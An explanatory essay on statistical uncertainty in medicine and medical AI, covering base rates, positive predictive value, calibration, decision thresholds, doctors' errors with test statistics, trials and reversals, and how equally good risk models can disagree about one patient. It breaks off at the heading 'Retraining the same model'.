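# Statistical unpredictability in medicine and AI: why neither should be treated as an infallible oracle

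## Probabilities, predictions and the idea of an infallible oracle

Statistical unpredictability in medicine means that a test, a risk score or an AI system can be right in a known share of cases while nobody can tell beforehand which cases those will be. The problem is much older than computers. In *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025) describe all medical practice as prediction. In their account, a doctor predicts how an illness will develop and tries to change its course, and even a diagnosis is a prediction, based on symptoms and test results, of a disease that nobody can see directly. Machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past data and applies it to new cases, suits medicine because both rely on prediction, which also leaves it open to error. They end by warning doctors against seeing medical AI as an "infallible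 oracle".

Treating a test or a model as an oracle means accepting its answer as settled, without asking how often it errs or whether it fits the case at hand. A physician writing on the medical opinion site KevinMD (2026) compares this to Delphi, where priests with their own agendas passed on the oracle's words, and wants doctors to ask whether any algorithm they use generalizes to "my patient population". Because the attitude is the user's, one doctor may treat a piece of software as an oracle while another doctor using the same software does not.

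BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that she judges to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If she takes the flag as settled, she orders a biopsy. If she doesn't, she wants to know how many of the nodules that the tool flags turn out to be malignant and whether its makers tested it on patients like hers, though she may well still order the biopsy.

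A fallible tool can still be useful. The guideline committee of NICE, which issues treatment guidance for the health service in England, agreed that no available tool is very good at distinguishing people who will have a heart attack or stroke from those who will not. It still recommended one because an estimate of risk helps a doctor and a patient decide whether prevention is worthwhile.

### Test results, risk estimates and written answers

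A test result is usually either positive or negative, but it often comes from comparing a continuous measurement with a cut-off. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, use the example of PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland. With a cut-off of 0.08, a man at 0.11 tests positive and a man at 0.03 tests negative. A man at 0.081 also tests positive, and the label doesn't show how close he was to testing negative.

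A risk estimate is the probability a model gives that a patient has, or will have, a particular condition or outcome. The ADNEX model, for instance, uses nine facts about a woman with an ovarian tumour, such as her age and the tumour's diameter, to estimate the probability that the tumour is malignant. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) explains that an estimate of 30% means we would expect 30 malignancies among 100 women with that estimate. A clinic that replaces the number with the label "low risk" or "high risk" loses some of this information.

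A language model, a system trained to predict text, answers in ordinary language. It calculates probabilities, but they are for the next piece of text, and the reader normally sees none of them. An answer such as "This is most likely a tension headache" comes with no figure and no record of how often such statements have proved true. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine* (Alli, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) warns of hallucination, which is output that is statistically plausible but inaccurate. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that language models asked to summarize or revise a clinical text can turn a doctor's "possible" into a definite finding. Measuring the error rate of written answers requires grading a large number of them, and a rate found for one type of question may not hold for another.

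### A thousand patients

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people for a disease that 20 of them (2%) have. That 2% is the base rate, or prevalence, the share of a population that has the condition before testing.

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, so a test with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of the 20 sick people and misses 4. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, so with 95% specificity it clears 931 of the 980 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 49.

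| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. At the clinic, 16 of the 65 alarms are right, so the value is about 25%. A test that is "95% specific" correctly clears 95% of healthy people, but a patient who hears the phrase may well conclude that her alarm is 95% certain. False alarms outnumber true ones because 980 of the people tested are healthy and only 20 have the condition, so even a 5% error rate produces 49 false alarms.

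Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. For any two events, it gives the probability of one once the other is known:

P(sick | alarm) = P(alarm | sick) × P(sick) / P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". An alarm can come from a sick person or from a healthy one, so P(alarm) is the sum of the two routes, and the rule becomes:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

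With the clinic's numbers that is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 0.246.

The rule can also be written in terms of odds, which separates the test's contribution from the population's. Before the test, the odds that a person is sick are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The odds after an alarm are therefore 16 to 49, which matches the 16 true and 49 false alarms in the table. *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* (Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff, 2026) gives cardiologists the rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence of disease. The test is good by this standard, yet about three out of four of its alarms are false. Both results are still informative, since an alarm raises the patient's probability of disease about twelvefold, and only 4 of the 935 people without an alarm (about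 0.4%) are sick.

The share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate. If 20% of the 1,000 people were sick, the same test would give 160 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 80% of alarms would be right. Haverkamp and colleagues make the calculation for a real algorithm that checks normal-looking heart tracings for signs of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). Its sensitivity is 79% and its specificity 79.5%. In a group where 8.4% of people have the condition, about 26% of its alarms are right, compared with 1.9% among 50-year-olds, about 0.5% of whom have it. They conclude that such an AI finding is not a diagnosis and should lead to longer heart monitoring before anyone considers treatment.

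### Ranking patients and stating probabilities

A model that estimates risk can have good discrimination and still perform badly in other respects. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen person without it. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 ranks about 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

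Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns each of 100 patients a 10% risk of an outcome, about 10 of them will have it.

A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose a calibrated model's estimates are all below 50%. Doubling every estimate moves a patient at 4% to 8% and a patient at 20% to 40%. The order of the patients does not change, so neither does the AUROC, but every probability is now twice what it should be.

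The same thing happens with models in actual use. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In the same 2 million patients, QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had one of 0.776, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overstated the risk. If doctors intervened at an estimated risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing by AUROC alone would therefore slightly favour NICE Framingham, the model that leads to overtreatment.

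Conversely, a model can be calibrated without helping to identify who is sick. This would be true of a model that assigned a 2% risk to each of the clinic's 1,000 people, 2% of whom are sick.

A model can also be well calibrated for a group as a whole but not for the subgroups within it. Imagine 100 patients, all with an estimated risk of 10%, of whom 10 fall ill. If 8 of those 10 were among the 50 smokers and 2 were among the 50 non-smokers, the estimate was too low for the smokers and too high for the non-smokers. Van Calster and colleagues regard agreement between estimated and observed risk for every combination of patient characteristics as a utopian goal. A doctor can therefore reasonably ask for which group a model's calibration was checked.

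### From a probability to an action

A decision threshold is the risk estimate at or above which a doctor or a guideline recommends an action, such as surgery. NICE, for example, recommends that doctors offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to adults whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, explain the value judgement in that figure. Of ten people at exactly 10% risk, on average one will have a heart attack or stroke and nine will not, so treating people at or above the threshold makes sense if failing to treat that one person is at least nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

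The same comparison gives a general rule. Let H be the harm of acting on a healthy person and B the benefit of acting on a sick one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of disease times B exceeds the probability of health times H, that is, when the risk estimate exceeds H / (H + B).

Wynants and colleagues calculate this threshold for ADNEX, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They estimate 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5% for an unneeded operation on a benign tumour. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, about 6%. These inputs are rough, and false alarms might be counted as more harmful in a country with long waiting lists. The threshold also assumes that the model is calibrated.

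At a risk threshold of 6%, ADNEX detects 98% of the cancers and correctly classifies 61% of the benign tumours. At a threshold of 50%, it detects 76% of the cancers and correctly classifies 90% of the benign tumours. A risk model's sensitivity therefore depends on the threshold, and a brochure that gives only one of the two is incomplete.

Thresholds also make it easy to misread a recommendation. A woman with an estimate of 8% is above the 6% threshold for surgery, yet about 92 of 100 women with her estimate have a benign tumour. The advice to operate can still be sound, but it doesn't mean that the computer has found cancer. NICE allows for exceptions below its own 10% threshold, telling doctors not to rule out a statin for someone who has an informed preference for taking one.

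### A single result and an error rate

In the clinic with 1,000 patients, doctors can predict that about a quarter of the 65 people flagged will be sick, but they can't tell which ones from the alarm, because it looks the same for sick and healthy people.

Even the share of alarms that are true is steady only in large numbers. A second clinic with the same test and base rate would be unlikely to get exactly 16 true alarms and 49 false ones. With 65 alarms, chance alone can put the share of true ones anywhere between about 14% and 35%. Among 100,000 people, with some 6,500 alarms, it should be within about one percentage point of 24.6%. These figures assume that the test and the population stay the same.

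The same is true of risk estimates. Alli and colleagues give the example of lung cancer, which 14% of smokers develop by the age of 80. A doctor with no better information applies this figure to a 65-year-old smoker. Whether or not the patient develops the disease, his outcome cannot show if the estimate was right, because a correct probability of 14% means that 14 out of 100 such men will develop it. Part of this uncertainty would remain even with the best possible model (aleatoric uncertainty), and part comes from not knowing which model is best or whether it fits the setting (epistemic uncertainty).

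A single case can refute a risk estimate only if the estimate is 0% or 100%, as an infallible oracle's would be. If a model gives a patient a 10% risk of a heart attack and she has one, its makers can fairly reply that one such patient in ten does. But the estimate can still be tested across many patients. Among 1,000 people with an estimate of 10%, about 100 heart attacks would be expected, and 200 would mean that the model badly underestimates their risk.

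Knowing the error rate helps only if the person who receives the answer acts on that knowledge. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which means arrangements that let people check, correct, override or stop them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

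## How medicine itself acts on uncertain evidence

Doctors used fallible tests, and drugs that help only some patients, long before they had AI. Since the 1970s, researchers studying how doctors handle probabilities have usually found that they greatly overestimate the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease. But medicine also relies on trials, and on rules for using the treatments that pass them, and some scholars think much the same approach would suit AI.

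### How doctors read a positive test

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a 5% false positive rate. The question was how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, if nothing is known about her symptoms. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that 18% correctly answered 2%, while 45% answered 95%. Among 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who is sick (assuming it misses nobody) and about 50 who are healthy, so roughly 1 positive result in 51 is correct. People who answer 95% seem to have subtracted the 5% from 100% and ignored how rare the disease is, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

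For *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the exercise at a single hospital, and most respondents again got it wrong. The most common answer was still 95%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer attributes much of the error to how the problem is worded. He recommends natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one group, like those in the table of 1,000 patients above. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998) describes a study in which 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf worked out the positive predictive values of four diagnostic tests. They were right in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as natural frequencies.

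One of the problems concerned mammograms. In the probability version, 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. In the frequency version, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the other 990. The frequencies make it easier to see that 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.5%. The doctors had been in practice for 14 years on average, yet *Simple tools for understanding risks* reports that those who saw the probabilities gave answers ranging from 1% to 90%. Two of these doctors could therefore have given women with the same mammogram result very different estimates of their chance of having cancer.

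Psychologists disagree about why the counts help. Some think evolution equipped people to reason about things they can count. Others think the counts make it clear which group is part of which. Johnson and Tubau point out that both sides agree that counts help, and that counts also require less arithmetic because they already include the base rate.

Training can help too. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out the chance that a woman with a positive screening mammogram has cancer. After they learned to turn probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. The article uses such results to argue against the view that people generally fail to reason by Bayes' rule. That seems fair as a claim about what doctors can learn, but the results are less reassuring about ordinary practice, where doctors often have to find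 the numbers before converting them. Even with natural frequencies, the German doctors gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Whiting, Davenport and colleagues reviewed 24 studies in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (2015). Thirteen of the studies reported how many participants correctly estimated the probability of disease after a test, and the share ranged from 0% to 61%. Most errors after a positive result were overestimates. Experience didn't reliably help. Two studies found no difference between students and qualified doctors, and in another, newly qualified doctors did better than experienced ones (29% correct against 15%). Doctors may also be poor judges of their own understanding. In one study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but when researchers interviewed them, only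 one could define any of these terms.

### Estimates that start too high

Most of these problems supply the base rate, but a doctor in a clinic has to estimate it. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary-care practitioners between June 2018 and November 2019. Each read four short patient descriptions and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel derived the correct ranges from published research.

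| Condition and test | Evidence before test | Median estimate before test | Evidence after positive result | Median estimate after positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), exercise stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

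The practitioners' estimates were already far too high before any test, which explains most of the final error for pneumonia. Their initial estimate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. A positive X-ray multiplies the odds by about 2.6, giving about 10 to 1, or 91%. Their median answer of 95% was close to that, so they reasoned fairly well from a bad starting point. For the stress test, however, a positive result should have raised their estimate from 10% to at most about 23%, but they raised it to 70%.

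These estimates matter because doctors act on them. After a positive stress test, 78% of the practitioners would have treated the patient for ischaemia, though she had at most an 11% chance of having it. In the urinary scenario, 71% would have given antibiotics after a positive culture to a man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. But a wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Morgan and colleagues note that doctors often have good reason to give antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely, so a doctor who puts the probability of pneumonia at 95% instead of 55% may still be right to prescribe them.

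The survey has limits. About half of the respondents were still in residency training, and none could consult a reference or a risk calculator. It also made them state a number before the test, which many doctors never do. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". But the pattern also appears outside the United States. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul and found overestimates in all six of their scenarios. After a positive smear test for cervical cancer, the median estimate was 50% and the correct figure was 0.14%. The physicians came closest on a positive COVID-19 test (99% against 95.4%), where the disease was common enough that nearly all positive results were correct.

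### From a trial's average to one patient

Treatment involves a further uncertainty that better arithmetic can't remove. A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, then compares the two groups' outcomes. The difference is an average, so it doesn't show which patients the treatment helped.

Breast screening is a good example. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* explains that when people say mammography reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, they mean that 1 fewer woman in 1,000 dies of it. Those two figures fit together only if about 4 women in 1,000 die without screening and 3 die with it. The 25% is the relative reduction (1 of the 4 deaths), and the absolute reduction is 0.004 − 0.003 = 0.001. The number needed to treat is the number of people who must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit, and it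 is 1 divided by the absolute reduction:

Number needed to treat = 1 / (0.004 − 0.003) = 1,000

A treatment that cut deaths from 40 to 30 per 1,000 would also have a relative reduction of 25%, but its number needed to treat would be 100. Someone who hears only "25%" can't tell the two treatments apart. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* lists relative risk, absolute risk and number needed to treat among the terms that confuse most people, including many clinicians.

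On the simplest reading, 996 of the 1,000 screened women would not have died of breast cancer even without screening, 3 die of it despite screening, and 1 survives because of screening. Nobody can identify that one woman, even afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the mammogram. This breakdown may be too simple, because a trial measures only the net difference in deaths. A treatment that saved three people in every 1,000 and killed two would show the same benefit of one life.

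Alli and colleagues describe this gap using the economist Ludwig von Mises's distinction between class probability, which concerns a group, and case probability, which concerns one individual. They think AI may narrow the gap by using more facts about each patient, but will never close it.

### Treatments that trials overturned

Doctors have also adopted many treatments before anyone ran a good trial of them. When a trial later finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or than doing less, researchers call this a medical reversal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 trials and counted 396 reversals (*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, 2019). Haslam, Gill and colleagues found 64 reversals in three leading oncology journals between 2009 and 2018, 44% of which concerned medications (*The frequency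 of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, 2021).

Researchers don't pick practices for trials at random, and they may be more likely to test one that somebody already doubts, so the trials don't show that about one in eight medical practices is useless. Reversals look less common when counted in guidelines instead of trials. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports 11 reversed recommendations in a sample of 129 guidelines. But its narrow definition excluded any recommendation that a society had replaced with a new one, and a society may also be slow to withdraw its own advice.

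Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The drugs did suppress them, but when a trial known as CAST compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients on the drugs died. Many doctors had seen no need for such a trial because they had a plausible explanation of why the treatment should work.

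### Drugs and models that nobody can fully explain

A treatment can also pass its trials without anyone knowing why it works. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gives the example of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, whose package leaflet states that its mechanism is unknown. Aspirin dates from 1897, but by his account nobody could explain how it works until 1995. Zittrain calls it "intellectual debt" when we use an answer now and put off understanding it. He thinks machine learning creates this debt in many more fields, because a model finds patterns that predict an outcome without supplying a theory of what causes it.

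Zittrain doesn't object to the debt as such, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. He worries about what happens as the debts accumulate. Without a theory, it is hard to foresee how a system will behave in unusual situations. Students at MIT imperceptibly changed a photograph of a cat, and Google's image classifier then classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Researchers have used a similar method to cause models to misclassify skin lesions. Someone has to make such images deliberately, so they should be rare in a clinic, although Zittrain points out that insurance fraud would be a motive.

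Unexplained systems may also interact. With drugs, the number of combinations to check grows much faster than the number of drugs (10 drugs form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950). Doctors discover many bad interactions only after the drugs are on sale. Zittrain expects the same problem with models that use one another's output. He also fears that research funding will move from explanations to answers, and that people will come to depend on a system as an oracle because it is usually right. He proposes keeping a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, and depositing important algorithms and datasets where academics can examine them.

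In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify it by testing. He is responding to critics who hold that a doctor who follows a system without being able to explain its output abandons a moral duty to the patient. Designers of older medical software could try to meet that demand for explanation because they built their programs from explicit knowledge of causes and principles for acting on it. London replies that the critics hold AI to a standard that medicine itself doesn't meet, since doctors often make opaque decisions.

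The heart drugs and modafinil support London's view, since the heart drugs failed when tested despite having an explanation, and modafinil passed without one. Zittrain could reply that a test covers only the conditions in which it was run, and that a theory can help people recognize when they have left those conditions. The two positions are closer than they look, because London asks for verified accuracy and Zittrain accepts that using something before anyone can explain it is often worthwhile. London has the better argument on whether hospitals may use tools that nobody can explain, but it covers only properly tested tools.

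London's position also leaves room for explanations that prove useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate account of a model's output, produced afterward, can make clinicians who work with the model more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Researchers can settle by experiment whether a particular kind of explanation has these effects, and such experiments provide the kind of evidence London wants.

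### What protects patients from a drug nobody understands

A patient who takes modafinil relies on a series of safeguards, none of which requires anyone to know how the drug works. Before approval, the manufacturer has to test it in people, usually starting with small studies of safety and dose and ending with randomized trials in patients. The regulator then approves it for the conditions in which the trials support its use. In the United States, these are sleepiness caused by narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work. The label also limits the dose, usually to 200 milligrams a day, and to half that for patients with severe liver disease.

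Trials are too small to catch rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people). Doctors, patients and manufacturers therefore keep reporting suspected side effects after approval. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency reviewed modafinil, weighed its skin and psychiatric reactions against the evidence of benefit, and recommended restricting it to narcolepsy. When the harm is bad enough, a drug is withdrawn. Merck stopped selling the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, after five years on the market, when a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

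These safeguards are imperfect. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for conditions that its label doesn't mention, and many side effects go unreported. Serious harms can take a long time to come to light, as happened with rofecoxib. Still, each safeguard gives somebody a chance to notice that a drug is doing less good or more harm than the trials suggested.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

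A modafinil tablet contains the same molecule today as it did in the trials. An AI model can change after its trial, because a developer can retrain it or adjust its decision threshold, and the hospital may then be using a version that nobody has tested on patients. This also lets developers correct a faulty model, which is impossible with a molecule. But a trial result applies only to the version tested, so somebody has to keep checking the tool after a hospital installs it.

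The practitioners in Morgan's survey mostly erred in the same direction, but they disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates of the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram ran from 30% to 80%. A patient who doubts one doctor can therefore learn something from another. But if two hospitals use the same AI model, it will make the same mistake about her in both, so a second opinion that relies on it adds nothing. A harmful drug also reaches many hospitals, but it may cause a rash or another symptom that a doctor can report. When a model wrongly clears a patient, the result looks like any other negative result, and if she later falls ill, her doctor may blame the disease rather than the model.

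The most serious difference is in testing. London's argument depends on verification, but many AI tools reach patients without a trial of whether those patients do better. In the United States, most AI medical devices enter the market because the regulator accepts that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually requires no such trial. Drug regulation is also imperfect, since regulators approve some drugs for their effect on a laboratory measurement or a scan. But showing only that a model detects disease accurately is even weaker evidence, because detection helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment.

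*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* warns that higher cancer survival rates with screening don't imply longer lives. Suppose a man will die of a cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it at 67, he dies within five years of his diagnosis, but if a scan finds it at 60, he counts as a five-year survivor. An AI tool that found such cancers earlier would raise survival rates without extending anyone's life, and only a trial that counted deaths would reveal this.

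## Why an accurate model can be wrong about one patient

A risk estimate, like a trial result, describes a group, here the patients with the same recorded characteristics. If one model gives a woman with an ovarian tumour a 10% risk of cancer, another that uses different characteristics, or handles the same ones differently, may give her 3% or 40%. Researchers comparing models patient by patient have found many such large differences, often between models that perform about equally well across the whole population.

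### One patient, many groups

A patient's estimated risk depends on which group of people we base it on, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains it with the example of estimating the chance that a woman named Alice will die in the next 12 months. We can count how many people in a group that includes Alice died within a year, but she belongs to many groups. If she is 60, smokes and runs marathons, then 60-year-old women, smokers and marathon runners will each have a different death rate, and all three rates are correct. We could look only at 60-year-old women who smoke and run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate, and we could always add another characteristic.

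Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces the point to John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that every individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Stern doubts that a patient has one "true" risk for a model to find. In his example, three of six patients will have an event such as a heart attack. A model puts three patients in a high-risk group, two of whom have the event, and three in a low-risk group, one of whom does. The high-risk group can contain any two of the three patients who have the event and any one of the three who don't, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible groupings. All nine have the same discrimination and calibration, but each patient is high-risk in some and low-risk in others.

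Two models can perform similarly across a group of patients and still give very different estimates for the same patient. Stern describes a 1995 comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues, who applied two models of the risk of death, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 intensive care patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their average estimates differed by only one percentage point. But for 19% of patients the two estimates were 10 to 20 points apart, and for another 20% they were more than 20 points apart. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they shared only three: coma, a measure of kidney function and the level of oxygen in the blood.

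*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because it treats probabilities as the predictions of models. On that view, two models can give the same patient different probabilities without either being false. *On Individual Risk* (2014) accepts that the problem has no unambiguous solution but argues that people can often defend a practical choice of group and can test a forecaster's probabilities against what happens in many cases. Both arguments seem right, so nobody needs to know a patient's "true" risk to check a model. But they don't help a doctor much when two models have passed the same checks and give her patient different estimates.

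### Where the uncertainty comes from

Two women with the same values for every variable in a model can still have different diagnoses, so even the best possible model would leave some uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining, epistemic uncertainty into estimation, model and applicability uncertainty.

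Estimation uncertainty arises because developers have data on a limited number of patients. If two teams each recruit 400 patients at the same hospital and build a model in the same way, they will get slightly different formulas, and so different estimates for the same patient.

Model uncertainty comes from the choices developers make. They may use regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, or decision trees, which repeatedly split patients into smaller groups. They also choose which facts to include and whether to enter age as a number or in bands.

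Applicability uncertainty concerns the use of a model in a particular place. Hospitals may have different patients, and they may define or measure the same thing differently, for example by using different laboratory kits for the same blood marker.

Most models give a patient a single number with no indication of its uncertainty. When a model adds a 95% confidence interval, the interval usually covers only estimation uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the developers' other choices were right.

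### 59,400 models and the same 100 women

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much each source matters. They started with 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium, between 1999 and 2015, and set aside 100 as test patients. Their models used six facts: the woman's age, the tumour's size, the share of it that was solid, the level of a blood marker called CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether small growths in the tumour had a blood supply.

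They then varied the choices that different developers might make. They built the model in 33 ways (27 versions of regression and 6 of tree-based methods) and handled the data in 6 ways (two definitions of size combined with three ways of dealing with missing CA125 results). The training patients came from one of 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. They ran each of the resulting 594 scenarios (33 × 6 × 3) on 100 random training samples, which produced 59,400 models, and used every model to estimate risk for the same 100 women.

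To find a woman's 95% range, they dropped the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of her estimates and took the distance between the lowest and highest that remained. A range of 0.39 means the middle 95% of her estimates covered 39 percentage points. They also calculated decision uncertainty, using 10% as the threshold for recommending surgery. If most models put a woman on one side of the threshold, her decision uncertainty is the share that put her on the other. It is 0% when all the models lead to the same decision and 50% when they split evenly.

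The table gives averages over the 100 women. "Sample only" means the researchers used a single scenario and changed only the random training sample.

| Patients in each training sample | 95% range, sample only | 95% range, everything varied | Decision uncertainty, sample only | Decision uncertainty, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
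| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, a developer who looked only at sampling would conclude that the estimates were very stable. When the other choices varied too, the average range of estimates was about ten times as wide, and one woman's range covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. AUROC, the usual measure of performance, did not reflect this variation, as its average was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row.

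More data narrowed the range in the "sample only" column because sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Going from 400 to 10,000 patients multiplies the sample by 25, so the range should fall to a fifth of 0.22, or 0.044, and it did almost exactly that. The differences between scenarios don't shrink in this way. About 23% of the tumours in Malmö were malignant, compared with about half of those in Rome. Adding patients from either city gives a more precise estimate of the risk in that city, so the two models converge on different answers.

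With 10,000 patients, the average range was 0.18 when only the way of building the model varied. For the main regression method, it was 0.11 when only the hospital varied and 0.09 when only the handling of the data varied.

The 0.39 may overstate how far apart equally good models would be. The 59,400 models were similar on average, but their individual AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so some of the extreme estimates could have come from poor models. One method of filling in missing CA125 results also used the patient's diagnosis, which a doctor wouldn't have when she needed the estimate. But every model used the same six facts, so the study left out the kind of difference that separated the two intensive care models. Barreñada and colleagues think that, overall, they underestimated the uncertainty.

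The runs with 2,000 and 10,000 patients used synthetic records, which a computer generated to resemble the real ones. With samples of 400, the researchers could also use real patients' records, and the average range was again 0.46.

### When a different estimate changes the decision

Suppose a woman has an ovarian tumour and 1,000 models estimate her risk of cancer. Without the lowest 25 and highest 25 estimates, the rest range from 4% to 31%, so her 95% range is 27 percentage points. 700 models put her at or above the 10% threshold for surgery and 300 put her below it, so her decision uncertainty is 30%. Her gynaecologist sees only the estimate from the hospital's own model, and recommends surgery if it is 16% but monitoring if it is 7%. If two hospitals each picked one of these models at random, they would give the woman opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

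A second woman's estimates run from 45% to 90%. Her range is wider, at 45 percentage points, but her decision uncertainty is zero because every model's estimate leads to surgery.

How much a changed decision matters also depends on the risk. With a threshold of 10%, the benefit of operating on a woman with cancer is nine times the harm (H) of operating on a woman without it. If p is her risk, the expected gain from surgery is 9H × p − H × (1 − p), or H × (10p − 1). This is 0.1H at a risk of 11% and 3H at 40%, so failing to operate gives up 30 times as much expected gain at 40% as at 11%. If two models give 9% and 11%, their recommendations differ but the choice has little effect on the expected outcome, whereas if they give 4% and 31%, one of them may be leading to a serious mistake.

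In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used five methods to predict deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, in 6,087 people with leg symptoms. The threshold was only 2%, because a missed clot can be fatal. One patient's estimates were 0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 2.8% and 10%, so whether the patient was above the threshold depended on the method. Another patient's estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, all above the threshold.

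Some of this variation came from error. Yusufujiang and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration in two of the five models explains part of it. They describe their neural network as well calibrated, but their figures imply that about 5% of the people to whom it gave a risk below 2% had a clot. If so, its estimates were too low around the 2% threshold used for the decision, and a doctor would have good reason to prefer plain logistic regression, which had a sensitivity of 98% at that threshold compared with the network's 82%.

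### Retraining the same model

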